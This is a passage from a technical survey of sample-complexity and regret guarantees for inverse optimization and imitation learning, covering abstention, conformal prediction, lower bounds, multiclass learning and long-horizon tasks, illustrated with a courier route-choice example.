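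If the learner has a finite list of K candidate parameters, its abstention rate can be bounded, but the bound is much higher than the error bound for ordinary learning. A candidate that sometimes disagrees with the expert causes an abstention in the leave-one-out test only if it fits every demonstration except the one set aside. This can happen for at most one of the T+1 demonstrations, so the average probability of abstaining is at most (K−1)/(T+1). With 1,000 candidates, about 100,000 demonstrations guarantee an average abstention rate of at most 1%. If the learner instead picks any candidate whose policy matches all the demonstrations, fewer than 1,000 demonstrations are enough to guarantee an error of at most 1% with 95% confidence. The abstaining learner needs more because it has to rule out every candidate that could be wrong in the context at hand, not just those that are wrong often.

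### Confidence sets for linear classifiers

In *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Han and colleagues study the same problem for an expert whose choices follow a linear score, and call it confidence set linear classification. The learner returns a classifier and a set of inputs on which the classifier is certain to match the expert. Its loss is the probability that a new input falls outside this set. They want such a set because a learner with a simulator can use it to generate new runs of the expert's behaviour, as long as the runs stay inside it.

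For two possible actions, they prove that no method can do better than the test above. Let K be the cone of all sums of nonnegative multiples of the training differences. The test certifies a new input if the difference between its two actions' features lies in K or in its mirror image −K. For any other input, whichever action the learner picks, some consistent parameter makes that choice wrong.

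They then work out the loss for one distribution. The input x is uniform on the unit sphere in d dimensions, and the difference between the two actions' features is x itself. For a sufficiently large number N of demonstrations, the expected loss lies, up to constant factors, between

d^(3/2)/(N√(log d)) and d^(3/2) log(d)/N.

Up to logarithms, the learner abstains at a rate of d^(3/2)/N, while the scenario bound on the average mismatch is about d/N. With 100 parameters, the extra factor of √d is 10. By the leave-one-out formula, about d^(3/2) demonstrations on average remain non-redundant, however many the learner collects.

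When the features of different states are unrelated, a learner knows the expert's action only in states it has already seen. Rajaraman and colleagues note that the loss is then the probability of meeting a new state, and that this probability averages at most on the order of the number of states divided by N. A linear score lets the learner certify unseen inputs, which is essential when no input repeats.

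They conjecture that d^(3/2)/N is the right rate for confidence set linear classification in general. If they mean this to cover every distribution of inputs, the stay-or-go example is a counterexample, because it has only two actions and three parameters but its loss is 1 for every N. The conjecture would then need some restriction on the distribution. The uniform sphere is favourable because its inputs come arbitrarily close to the expert's decision boundary from both sides. In the stay-or-go example, going always loses by the same amount, so the demonstrations never determine where the boundary is.

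Abstention also shows which demonstrations are worth collecting. If an action is already certified, asking the expert about it only adds a redundant constraint. A learner that sees contexts one at a time can therefore skip the expert whenever it would not abstain, and end up with the same consistency set as if it had asked every time. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2012), in *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification*, use this connection to turn coverage results into bounds on the number of labels. For linear classifiers and inputs drawn from a mixture of Gaussians, they obtain an exponential reduction in the labels needed. Where coverage stays at zero, as in the stay-or-go example, this strategy saves no labels.

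Certainty depends on the noiseless assumption. Suppose the courier once misreads the traffic and makes a choice that implies w is at least 6. The consistency set shrinks to the interval from 6 to 7.5, which excludes her true value of 5. The policy then takes the wrong route, without abstaining, whenever the best route changes at a value of w between 5 and 6. The mistake goes undetected unless a later choice leaves the consistency set empty.

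### Conformal sets and asking for help

Conformal prediction produces a set of actions that contains the expert's action with a chosen probability rather than with certainty, and it does not assume a noiseless expert. In KnowNo (Ren et al., 2023), a robot acts if this set contains a single action and otherwise asks a person for help.

For a linear score, the learner first computes θ̂ from one group of demonstrations. It then takes n further calibration demonstrations and records the suboptimality gap ℓ_θ̂(s,a) of each demonstrated action. Let q be the l-th highest of these n gaps. In a new context, the set contains every action whose gap is at most q.

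Suppose the courier's learner has w = 3 and q = 2. On the morning when the first route takes 70 minutes with 3 bad stops and the second takes 74 minutes with 2, the scores are −79 and −80. The second route's gap is 1, so both routes are in the set and the learner asks. If the second route took 80 minutes, its gap would be 7, and the learner would take the first route without asking.

The set misses the expert's action only if that action's gap is above q, which would place the gap among the l highest of the n+1 gaps. All n+1 contexts come from the same source, so by symmetry the probability of this is at most l/(n+1). With n = 199 and l = 10, the set contains the expert's action at least 95% of the time. This guarantee holds even if θ̂ is a poor estimate or no θ⋆ exists.

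That 95% is an average over calibration data as well as fresh contexts. A firm that calibrates once wants to know the miss rate for its own data. If gaps vary continuously, the miss rate exceeds ε exactly when fewer than l calibration gaps fall among the highest share ε of all possible gaps. This has probability

Σ C(n,i) ε^i (1−ε)^(n−i), with i running from 0 to l−1,

which is the sum from the scenario theorem with l in place of d. With n = 199, l = 10 and ε = 0.05, it equals about 46%, so nearly half of all firms would get a set that misses more than 5% of the time. Most of them would exceed 5% only slightly, because the miss rate has a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points.

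To be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 5%, the firm can keep l = 10 and use 311 calibration mornings. The average miss rate is then about 3.2%. Ties between gaps can only lower the actual miss rates. Unlike the scenario bound, these numbers do not depend on how many parameters the score has, but the firm needs additional demonstrations to train θ̂.

In the noiseless case, most calibration gaps may be exactly zero. If fewer than l are positive, then q = 0 and the conformal set is the learned argmax set. Calibration then bounds the set-level mismatch, but the set can still contain several tied actions, in which case the learner has to ask. If θ̂ were the zero vector, for example, the set would always contain every action and the learner would have to ask every time. The guarantee does not bound how often the set contains a single action, which depends on how well θ̂ separates the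 actions.

A policy that acts only on single-action sets errs only when such a set misses the expert's action, so its overall error rate is at most the miss rate. Its error rate in the contexts where it acts can be higher. For example, if the policy acts on 40% of mornings, and the sets miss the expert's route on 5% of all mornings, and all of those misses fall on mornings when the policy acts, then it takes the wrong route on 12.5% of the mornings when it acts.

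## How many demonstrations are necessary

The incenter estimator needs at most 1,568 demonstrations to match an expert with ten parameters on 99% of new contexts, with 95% confidence, though a better learner might need fewer. The sample complexity of a learning problem is the smallest number of demonstrations with which some learner can guarantee a mismatch of at most ε with confidence 1−β, whatever the expert's parameter and the distribution of contexts. The incenter guarantee shows that the sample complexity is at most a constant times (d + log(1/β))/ε for action-level mismatch and finitely many actions. In the worst case, no learner can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

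### A lower bound for every learner

Proposition 3.1 in the revised version of Fatemi and colleagues' paper covers every learner, including those that act at random or do not use a linear score. For small enough ε and β, if T is at most a certain constant times (d + log(1/β))/ε, then for each learner there is an expert and a distribution of contexts for which the action-level mismatch exceeds ε with probability at least β.

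The proof turns a known classification problem into an imitation problem with two actions. The features of action 0 are always zero, and the features of action 1 are the context vector s. The expert therefore takes action 1 when ⟨θ⋆, s⟩ is positive and action 0 when it is negative, so the expert is a linear classifier. In 1989, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler, Kearns and Valiant proved a lower bound for such problems based on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the classifiers can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers through the origin, the VC dimension is d.

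A simple case shows where the bound comes from. Let the contexts be the d coordinate directions, and let a coin flip determine the sign of each weight. The expert's action in the i-th context depends only on the sign of the i-th weight, so a demonstration in one context gives no information about the expert's action in the others. One context is common, with probability 1−8ε, and the other d−1 each have probability 8ε/(d−1).

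With T ≤ (d−1)/(16ε) demonstrations, on average at most (d−1)/2 come from rare contexts, so on average at least half of the rare contexts remain unseen. Any policy is wrong in half of the unseen contexts on average over the coin flips, so the expected mismatch is at least 8ε × ½ × ½ = 2ε. Because the mismatch on rare contexts is at most 8ε, it must exceed ε with probability at least 1/7. This probability is an average over the coin flips, so for at least one choice of signs the mismatch exceeds ε with probability at least 1/7.

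A single rare context, with probability just above ε, is enough to show that the log(1/β) term is necessary. With probability about (1−ε)^T, the context appears in none of the T demonstrations, and the learner then guesses wrong half the time. The failure probability therefore stays above β until T reaches about log(1/(2β))/ε.

These arguments do not determine the exact constant. For ten parameters, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, suppose nine rare contexts each have a probability just above 0.5%, so that two wrong guesses push the error above 1%. After 490 demonstrations, the error still exceeds 1% about 5.4% of the time, whatever the learner does, which is more often than β allows. The number of demonstrations necessary in the worst case is therefore between 490 and 1,568.

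A lower bound on set-level mismatch must specify how the learner chooses its parameter, because a learner that returns the zero vector never makes a set-level error.

### One problem that is hard for many estimators

Theorem 3.2 does this for learners that solve the scenario program without a margin and use a linear objective. Each context s is a random direction in d dimensions, drawn from a distribution with a density on the unit sphere. An action is a number a between −1 and 1. The parameter is θ = (1, x), where x contains d free weights, and the score is

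−2|a| + a + a⟨s, x⟩.

The true parameter has x = 0. The expert's score is then −2|a| + a, which is highest at a = 0, so the expert always chooses 0. Under another x, action 1 scores ⟨s, x⟩ − 1 and action −1 scores −⟨s, x⟩ − 3. Action 0 always scores zero, so it remains a best action exactly when

−3 ≤ ⟨s, x⟩ ≤ 1.

Each demonstration therefore confines x to a strip between two parallel hyperplanes. This extends the earlier stay-or-go example, where each demonstration gave only the upper limit.

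Suppose contexts are uniform on the circle in two dimensions, and the learner has seen (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both coordinates of x must then lie between −3 and 1. A learner that maximises x₁ + x₂ picks the corner (1, 1) and errs in every context whose direction lies strictly between the two it has seen, which is a quarter of all contexts. A learner that minimises x₁ + x₂ picks (−3, −3) and errs in about 67% of contexts.

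In d dimensions, T ≥ d random strips almost surely enclose a bounded polytope, and a linear objective has its optimum at a corner, where exactly d hyperplanes meet. The two sides of a strip are parallel, so these hyperplanes come from d different demonstrations, and removing any one of these demonstrations would change the solution. The program is therefore fully supported, so Campi and Garatti's upper limit on the probability of a mismatch above ε is exact.

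With ten free weights, these learners need 1,568 demonstrations for ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05. The set-level bound of Fatemi and colleagues requires slightly more because it also counts the fixed weight.

### Choosing the learner first or the problem first

Proposition 3.1 gives a hard problem for each learner and each T, but a different learner might do well on that problem. Theorem 3.2 gives a single problem that is hard for every linear objective and every T ≥ d. A result of the second kind is stronger when both cover the same set of learners, because even a learner chosen to suit the problem cannot do well. Here the sets of learners differ, so neither result implies the other.

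The objectives in Theorem 3.2 have the form J(θ) = f(⟨c, θ⟩ + b), where f is strictly increasing or strictly decreasing and ⟨c, θ⟩ is not constant on Θ. The theorem would be false without some restriction on the objectives, because once the problem is fixed, J(θ) = ‖θ − θ⋆‖² would be allowed, and it selects the true parameter before the learner has seen any data. Fatemi and colleagues give this as their reason for the restriction.

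But the restriction also excludes ordinary objectives that happen to do well on this problem. The true parameter (1, 0) is the shortest vector in Θ, so minimising ‖θ‖² returns it immediately. The incenter does almost as well. Its estimate (p, x) must satisfy p ≥ √2 + ⟨s_t, x⟩ in every training context to meet the margin for action 1. The vector (√2, 0) meets this margin and the one for action −1, so the estimate has length at most √2. If ⟨s_t, x⟩ ≥ 0 for at least one training context, then p ≥ √2, so x = 0 and the estimate is (√2, 0), which never errs.

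The incenter can therefore err only if all the training contexts lie in one half of the sphere. For uniform contexts in ten dimensions, the probability of this after 40 demonstrations is about 0.05%, whereas the learners in Theorem 3.2 still err on 10/41 of contexts on average, or about 24%.

Changing the features so that the strips surround a point far from the origin, instead of x = 0, restores the lower bound for the objective ‖θ‖² without a margin. Squared length is then almost linear over the small region that the demonstrations leave, so its minimum is again usually at a corner. As the point moves further away, the failure probability for any given T approaches the formula's value. This argument does not carry over directly to the incenter, whose guarantee is optimal up to a constant factor by Proposition 3.1 but may not have the best constant.

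### The cost of covering every consistent parameter

The scenario theorem does not cover a parameter that a manager picks by hand from the consistency set. A guarantee for that choice has to cover all consistent parameters at once, and VC theory provides one. Fatemi and colleagues apply it to the classifiers described earlier, which accept exactly the actions in the argmax set. If these classifiers have VC dimension v, every consistent parameter has, with confidence 1−β, a set-level mismatch of at most a constant times

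(v log(T/v) + log(1/β))/T.

This bound has an extra logarithm, and v depends on the shape of the whole class of classifiers, so it need not equal d.

The problem with strips shows why the logarithm appears. In two dimensions, once there are enough demonstrations, each corner of the polygon lies between two neighbouring training contexts on the circle. The parameter at that corner errs in every context between them, so the worst consistent parameter errs with a probability equal to the largest gap between neighbours. For 1,000 uniform contexts, the largest gap averages about 0.75% of the circle, while a linear objective chosen in advance has an average mismatch of 2/1,001, or about 0.2%. To be 95% confident of a mismatch of at most 1%, the manager needs about 980 demonstrations for the worst consistent parameter and 473 for the linear objective.

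*Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) studies when a learner can avoid the logarithm for two labels. Hanneke had shown in 2016 that a majority vote over well-chosen classifiers always avoids it, but the vote may not belong to the class. A proper learner, which must return a member of the class, sometimes cannot avoid it. For linear classifiers, however, Bousquet and colleagues prove that a proper learner, the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), has the optimal sample complexity, of order (d + log(1/β))/ε.

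Their proof uses stable compression. The learner can reconstruct its classifier from at most ℓ of the m training examples, and removing any of the others does not change which ones it keeps. With confidence 1−β, the error is then below

(2/(m − 2ℓ)) (ℓ log 4 + log(1/β)).

The examples that an SVM keeps play the same role as support constraints in a scenario program. With ℓ = 10, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, this formula requires 3,392 examples, compared with 1,568 from the scenario theorem.

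Bousquet and colleagues describe the high-probability rate for SVMs as a question open since 1974, when Vapnik and Chervonenkis essentially asked it. But a hard-margin SVM is a convex program with one constraint per example, and misclassifying an example violates that example's constraint. The rate therefore appears to follow from a theorem that Campi and Garatti published in 2008.

### More than two actions

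With more than two actions, the VC dimension no longer applies directly, and the Natarajan dimension takes its place. This is the largest number of contexts that can each be assigned a pair of different actions so that, for every way of choosing one action from each pair, some policy in the class makes exactly those choices. According to *Multiclass learnability and the ERM principle* (2013), the Natarajan dimension determines the sample complexity of classes that stay the same when the actions are renamed.

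*Optimal Learners for Multiclass Problems* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2014) shows that the Natarajan dimension of a linear class with d weights is at most d. It can be nearly that large. If each of k actions has its own weights on n features, then d = nk and the dimension is at least (n−1)(k−1). With ten features and 15 actions, for example, it lies between 126 and 150. The number of demonstrations needed then grows with the number of actions, because each new action adds n weights to learn.

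Even when the number of weights is fixed, some consistent learners need more data as the number of actions grows. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz start from a class with one policy for each subset A of a finite set of contexts. That policy takes an action labelled A in the contexts in A and a default action everywhere else, so a single demonstration of a labelled action identifies the whole policy.

Suppose the expert always takes the default action. A learner that assumes the default in unseen contexts is always right. Another learner might choose the policy whose subset contains every unseen context. That policy is also consistent with the demonstrations, but it is wrong in all the unseen contexts. With 100 contexts there are more than 2¹⁰⁰ actions, and the second learner must see almost every context before it does well. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz reproduce the effect with linear scores, where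 the worst consistent learner can need more demonstrations by a factor of log|A|, where |A| is the number of actions.

They avoid this factor by choosing a particular consistent parameter. For every rejected action, their learner subtracts that action's features from those of the expert's action, and it returns the shortest vector in the convex hull of these differences. At most d demonstrations determine this vector, so a compression bound gives a sample complexity of order (d log(1/ε) + log(1/β))/ε.

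Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's learner is very close to the incenter. Up to scaling, its vector minimises ‖θ‖² subject to a margin of 1 against every alternative, whereas the incenter requires a margin of ‖δ‖. In the courier example, it gives w = 5.25, while the incenter gives 4.33. With finitely many actions, this program also satisfies the conditions of the scenario theorem, so N(ε,β) demonstrations are enough for the 2014 learner too. Fatemi and colleagues rightly claim a better bound than Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's because they remove the factor log(1/ε), but the improvement comes from the analysis, not from a better learner.

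For general classes, Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz proposed what is now called the DS dimension. It is the largest n for which the class produces, on some n contexts, a nonempty finite set F of action patterns such that, for each pattern in F and each of the n contexts, F contains another pattern that differs only in that context. With two actions it equals the VC dimension, and it is always at least the Natarajan dimension.

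*The Optimal Sample Complexity of Multiclass and List Learning* (Pabbaraju, 2026) proves that 9.64(D + log(2/β))/ε demonstrations are enough for any class with DS dimension D. Earlier upper bounds grew like D^1.5. A lower bound of the same form already existed, so the sample complexity is now known up to a constant factor.

For linear scores with finitely many actions, D is at most 2d, by the leave-one-out argument used earlier. If we draw the expert's pattern at random from F and hide its action in one context, at least two actions are equally likely there, so any learner errs at least half the time. Hiding the action in each of the n contexts in turn therefore produces at least n/2 errors on average. The incenter makes at most d errors in such a test, so n ≤ 2d.

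Pabbaraju's theorem thus gives linear scores the same rate as the incenter, but with a larger constant. For ten weights, ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, it guarantees success with about 22,800 demonstrations. Its learner is impractical in general because it takes a majority vote over predictors that compare every pattern consistent with the data. Computing the incenter only requires solving one convex program.

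### Predicting a list of actions

Pabbaraju also treats list learning, in which the learner returns up to ℓ actions and errs only if the correct one is missing. This is set-level mismatch with a limit on the size of the set. The sample complexity has the same form as before, but with the ℓ-DS dimension replacing D. The ℓ-DS dimension requires every pattern to have at least ℓ neighbours in each context, where D requires only one. If there are two actions and the list may hold both, the dimension is zero and the learner needs no data.

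Hanneke and colleagues describe list learning as dual to the problem with several correct answers, because the several actions come from the learner in list learning and from the target in the other problem.

### What the 2026 result adds

Fatemi and colleagues describe their work as the first to give tight generalisation guarantees for inverse optimization. The rate was already known for two actions, and their lower bound for every learner is the 1989 result in a new setting. The main advance is recognising that the scenario theorem applies to an expert with any number of actions, including infinitely many if the consistency set has an interior. This gives an action-level guarantee with small explicit constants and a learner that is practical to compute when the actions can be listed. The strip problem is also new, and it shows that the scenario formula is exact for a natural family of inverse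 optimization estimators.

### The comparison with best-arm identification

Fatemi and colleagues also write that their action-level guarantee brings inverse optimization into line with results on best-arm identification. In that problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called arms, sees a noisy reward each time, and must eventually name the arm with the highest average reward. In both problems, picking anything but the best option is an error, but the best option is hard to find for different reasons.

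Suppose a delivery firm could not watch its courier choose routes and could only measure how well each one suited her, with normally distributed noise of standard deviation 10. On her first morning, routes A and B have true scores of −80 and −76. The firm would need about 34 measurements of each route to identify the better one with 95% confidence by comparing averages. If the scores differed by only 1, it would need about 540 of each. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the scores.

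A demonstration shows the best action directly, even if it scores only slightly higher than the alternatives. If every score difference were a thousand times smaller, the noiseless courier would make the same choices, so the learner would have the same consistency set and need the same number of demonstrations. This is why (d + log(1/β))/ε does not depend on the size of the gap.

The error level ε has no counterpart in the basic bandit problem, which has a single set of arms and no new contexts. A bandit learner also chooses which arm to try next, while the learner here receives contexts at random. Fatemi and colleagues cite a textbook on bandits but do not compare their rate with any bandit bound. The comparison therefore applies to the goal of picking the best action, but not to the amount of data needed.

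## What agreement on one decision implies for regret and for long tasks

A mismatch probability counts every wrong action equally, whether it wastes a minute or an hour. It also covers only a single decision, while many tasks require a long series of decisions that depend on each other. If the features are bounded, a small mismatch probability implies a small regret, which is the score lost by taking the learner's action instead of the expert's. For long tasks, the scenario theorem still applies if each complete run counts as one demonstration. If every step uses the same parameters, the number of runs needed doesn't grow with the length of the task.

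### From mismatch to regret

The regret of one decision, measured with the expert's true parameters, is

r(s) = ⟨θ⋆, ψ(s,a⋆(s)) − ψ(s,â(s))⟩.

It is zero when the policy takes the expert's action. Otherwise it is at most ‖θ⋆‖B, where B is again the largest possible length of a feature difference. If the action-level mismatch is at most ε, Fatemi and colleagues therefore obtain

E[r(s)] ≤ ‖θ⋆‖Bε.

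With N(ε,β) demonstrations, the incenter estimator achieves this with confidence 1−β. The features must be bounded, because otherwise a very rare error could cause arbitrarily large regret.

Suppose the routes offered to the courier on any one morning never differ by more than 30 minutes and 4 bad stops. Then B is about 30.3 and ‖θ⋆‖ is about 5.1, so a mismatch of 1% implies an expected regret of at most about 1.5 minutes per morning. But the worst route is at most 30 + 5 × 4 = 50 minutes worse than the best, which gives a tighter bound of 0.5 minutes. A designer who knows roughly how bad the worst action can be should use that number instead of ‖θ⋆‖B.

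A set-level guarantee doesn't limit regret in this way. In the square example, the estimate (1, 0, 0) had no set-level error. With the "largest a₂" rule, the policy is wrong in half of all contexts and loses 2 each time, so its expected regret is 1. If it picks the point closest to the origin instead, it is wrong in every context but loses only 1 each time. Its action-level mismatch doubles, but its expected regret is still 1.

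The angle α between θ̂ and θ⋆ also gives a bound on regret, without any probabilities. Suppose α is less than 90 degrees. The policy's action scores at least as well as the expert's under θ̂, so the feature difference δ makes an angle of at most 90 degrees with θ̂, and so at most 90 + α degrees with θ⋆. The regret is therefore at most ‖θ⋆‖‖δ‖ sin α. After two mornings, the courier's incenter estimate was within 5.4 degrees of every consistent parameter, so the regret from any error is at most 0.48 times the length of δ. Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, in *Contextual Inverse Optimization* (2021), base their worst-case analysis on such an angle and prove that no policy can guarantee a lower worst-case regret than their circumcenter policy.

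The angle also explains why errors often cause less regret as the learner improves. Suppose a courier has two routes each morning, and the longer one avoids one bad stop but takes between 0 and 5 extra minutes, all equally likely. The courier always takes the longer route. After T demonstrations, a learner that uses the smallest consistent w, starting from zero, errs on an average of 1/(T+1) of mornings, but its average regret is 5/((T+1)(T+2)) minutes. After 99 mornings, the error rate is 1% and the expected regret is 0.0005 minutes, a hundred times less than the 0.05 minutes that the general argument gives.

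### Regret over many rounds

In practice, a firm may keep learning while it uses its policy. Each morning the learner fits θ̂ to all earlier demonstrations, recommends a route and then sees which one the courier takes. On morning t it has t−1 demonstrations, so the bound on the average mismatch becomes d/t. The first d mornings may all be errors. Adding up the rest gives a bound on the expected cumulative regret:

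E[R_T] ≤ ‖θ⋆‖B (d + d/(d+1) + … + d/T) ≤ ‖θ⋆‖B d (1 + log(T/d)).

With ten parameters, the learner makes at most 56 errors on average in the first 1,000 rounds, and each doubling of the number of rounds adds at most seven more.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove a bound that holds with confidence 1−β. They apply the incenter theorem to every round with a much smaller failure probability, and then limit how far the actual regret can exceed its expected value. The result is of order

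‖θ⋆‖B (d + log(T/β))(1 + log(T/d)).

For ten parameters, 1,000 rounds and β = 0.05, the explicit formula gives 211 times the largest possible loss, compared with 56 times for the average.

### Contexts chosen by an adversary

These bounds assume that contexts are drawn independently from one distribution. Most earlier work on this online problem instead lets an adversary choose each context after seeing everything the learner has done, as long as the expert still takes the best action under a fixed θ⋆. Besbes and colleagues obtained a cumulative regret of order d⁴ log T in this setting. *Contextual Recommendations and Low-Regret Cutting-Plane Algorithms* (Gollapudi, Guruganesh and colleagues, 2021) reduced it to d log T with a method that chooses a central point of the region where θ⋆ can still lie, so that each error removes a large part of that region. *Online Inverse Linear Optimization*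 (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) achieved the same rate with a method whose computation per round does not grow with T.

The stochastic rate of Fatemi and colleagues is about the same as these adversarial ones, although its contexts are much more benign. They argue that this is unavoidable for some estimators. In the strip problem from the previous section, every error costs at least 1, and a learner that minimises a linear objective errs with an average probability of at least d/t in round t. Its expected regret is therefore at least

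d log((T+1)/(d+1)),

or about 45 for ten free weights and 1,000 rounds. They conclude that, for this class of estimators, random contexts are effectively no easier than adversarial ones.

This lower bound applies only to that class. It does not cover the incenter, which almost never errs on the strip problem after seeing a few dozen contexts. The lower bound in Proposition 3.1 covers all learners, but it may use a different hard problem for each T, so one cannot add up its error rates over the rounds of a single problem.

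A newer result shows that the logarithm can be avoided. *Tight Regret Bound for Online Inverse Linear Optimization via Multiscale Matrix Weights* (Sakaue, 2026) gives a randomised learner whose expected regret is at most a constant times √d for every T, when θ⋆ and all feature vectors have length at most 1. The adversary may also randomise, so the result includes independent contexts. It also applies to the strip problem, because the features and true parameter there have bounded length. On that problem, the total regret of Sakaue's learner stays bounded, while that of the linear-objective learners grows like log T.

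Sakaue's learner compares the available actions in pairs at several levels of accuracy instead of relying on one estimate of θ⋆. It then draws an action from a distribution chosen so that no alternative is better on average according to these comparisons. It updates the comparisons after observing the expert's action.

No learner can improve on a regret of √d by more than a constant factor. Suppose a coin flip sets each of the d weights to either 1/√d or −1/√d, and round i offers a choice between the i-th coordinate direction and its opposite. The learner has no information about the i-th sign, so it guesses wrong half the time and loses 2/√d when it does. Over d rounds, its expected regret is √d. Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues give a lower bound of order d, which is consistent with this result because they scale the problem differently.

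Sakaue's result is so far only of theoretical interest, because the proved constant is 2²¹ (about two million) and the learner's computation can grow exponentially with d. Sakaue also reports a 2026 method by Cai and others that has regret of order d, again for every T, and needs only one optimisation and about d² arithmetic operations per round.

Total regret can stay bounded while the number of errors grows without limit. In the two-route example above, the learner's total expected regret never exceeds five minutes, but its expected number of errors grows like log T.

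The number of errors can also be bounded when the actions have a suitable structure. *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Oki and Sakaue, 2026) studies M-convex sets, in which an action is optimal if no exchange of single units improves it. Suppose there are 20 types of parcel with different values, and a courier who can carry five parcels always takes the most valuable ones available. Each choice shows that every type she took is worth more than every available type she left. The learner ranks the types in any order that fits these comparisons. If it predicts the wrong selection, her choice must reveal a comparison it did not have. There are 190 pairs of types, so the learner makes at most 190 errors, however long it runs and however the parcels arrive. Oki and Sakaue refine this method to get regret of order d log d.

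### Errors that compound

Many tasks require a series of decisions. A courier who chooses her next address after each delivery also determines where she will be when she chooses again. One run of such a task is called a trajectory, and its number of decisions is the horizon H. The contexts within a trajectory are not independent. When a policy acts alone, one wrong choice can also take it to places that the expert never visits, where the demonstrations give no guidance.

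Suppose each of a task's H steps earns a reward between 0 and 1, and the policy disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step of the expert's trajectories. Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that the policy's expected loss of reward is at most of order εH². Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) give an informal explanation in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*. The first error occurs at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and if the policy never recovers, it loses the reward from the remaining H−t+1 steps. For ε = 0.01, the expected loss is about 0.5 in a task of 10 steps and about 37, roughly 70 times as much, in a task of 100 steps.

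Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues show that no learner can avoid this growth in tabular problems, where the set S of states is finite and the expert's action in one state gives no information about its action in any other. The expert's choice in a state may also change from step to step. With N expert trajectories, behaviour cloning has an expected loss of at most order |S|H²/N, and no learner can improve on this by more than a constant factor, even if it can act in the environment and ask the expert what to do in each state it reaches.

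The leave-one-out argument from earlier sections gives the same upper bound. Suppose we set aside one of N+1 trajectories and copy the expert's actions from the others. The copied policy disagrees with the trajectory set aside only if that trajectory visits some state at a step when no other trajectory does. Each combination of state and step can cause this for at most one trajectory, so at most |S|H of the N+1 trajectories can produce a disagreement when set aside. The average probability of a disagreement is therefore at most |S|H/(N+1), and a disagreement adds at most H to the regret. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, whatever the step, at most |S| trajectories can produce a disagreement, which removes one factor of H from the bound.

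A learner that knows how actions change the state can do better, even when the expert's choices vary by step. For this case, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues give a method with loss at most of order |S|H^(3/2)/N. It copies the expert in states that appear in the data, and elsewhere chooses actions that make its distribution of states resemble the expert's.

### One trajectory as one sample

The same idea extends the incenter guarantee to long tasks. The following derivation combines results from earlier sections and is not in the paper by Fatemi and colleagues. Suppose the firm has n independent trajectories from a noiseless expert, and one θ⋆ explains the expert's choice at every step. The learner requires the incenter margin at all steps of each trajectory:

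max over h = 1, …, H of ℓ^in_θ(s_h, a_h) ≤ 0.

The maximum of convex functions is convex, so a whole trajectory contributes one convex constraint, just as a context with a million routes did. The trajectories are independent even though their steps are not. The scenario theorem therefore applies with n trajectories in place of T demonstrations and the same d. With confidence 1−β, the probability that the policy disagrees with the expert anywhere on a fresh expert trajectory is at most

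2(d + log(1/β))/n.

The horizon does not appear in the bound. The learner solves the same program as it would with all nH decisions listed separately, so only the analysis changes.

This guarantee concerns trajectories that the expert produces, but it carries over to trajectories that the policy produces itself. Imagine that the expert and the policy start in the same state and meet the same traffic whenever they make the same choices. Until their first disagreement, they visit the same states and take the same actions. The policy's run thus departs from the expert's exactly when the policy would have disagreed somewhere on the expert's run. If a complete run earns a total reward between 0 and R, the policy's expected loss is at most

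2R(d + log(1/β))/n.

When the reward at each step can be as high as 1, R equals H and the loss grows linearly with the horizon instead of quadratically. When only the outcome counts, such as whether all parcels arrive by noon, R is 1 and the bound does not depend on the horizon.

If the expert uses different parameters at each step, the learner has to estimate dH parameters, so dH replaces d in the bound. The loss can again grow like H² when every step earns a reward. The tabular lower bound shows that no learner can avoid this in general.

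The table shows how many trajectories are enough to be 95% confident that the policy agrees with the expert at every step in at least 99% of runs. The last column uses the same shared parameters but a weaker argument, which takes one decision at random from each trajectory, bounds the error per step by 0.01/H and adds up the errors over all steps.

| Horizon H | Ten parameters shared by all steps | Ten separate parameters per step | Shared parameters, bound per step |
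|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,568 | 1,568 | 1,568 |
| 10 | 1,568 | 11,691 | 15,702 |
| 100 | 1,568 | about 105,000 | about 157,000 |

The single-step argument gives a loose bound because it covers the case where every error falls in a different run. The trajectory argument directly bounds the share of runs that contain any error.

Sharing parameters is a strong assumption because the same weights must fit the courier's first choice in the morning and her last in the evening. She might drive past a nearby address now because it will be easier to reach later, so the features must also describe how each choice affects the rest of the day. The trajectories must also be independent, so parcels left over from yesterday are still a problem.

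### Log-loss behaviour cloning

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, prove a bound of the same kind for much more general policies, including neural networks. They study behaviour cloning with the log loss, which chooses the policy that gives the demonstrated actions the highest probability. For a finite class of K policies that includes a deterministic expert, the expected loss of reward after n trajectories is, with confidence 1−β, at most

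8R log(2K/β)/n.

Their proof also compares whole trajectories. Maximising the probability of the demonstrated actions gives a policy whose distribution of trajectories is close to the expert's. If the expert is deterministic, this limits the probability that the two disagree at least once during a run. That probability is the same whether the expert or the policy is in control, so errors do not compound. Foster and colleagues credit Rajaraman and others with a similar 2021 result for linear policies. When linear scores determine the action probabilities, their own method gives a loss of order Rd/n, up to logarithms.

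The incenter bound has smaller constants but covers only deterministic choices with a linear score. A comparison for finite classes shows how much the constants matter. With 1,000 candidate policies and 95% confidence, the formula of Foster and colleagues requires about 8,500 trajectories to limit the loss to 1% of R. If all the candidates are deterministic, fewer than 1,000 trajectories are enough, because a candidate that departs from the expert in more than 1% of runs is very unlikely to match the expert in every trajectory.

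Foster and colleagues attribute the improvement over the classical εH² bound partly to the log loss, which is useful when policies give actions probabilities between 0 and 1. For a class of deterministic policies that contains the expert, the log loss makes no difference, and the improvement comes entirely from counting trajectories instead of steps. The log loss is infinite for any policy that disagrees with a demonstrated action, so minimising it means matching every demonstration. Minimising the number of errors does the same.

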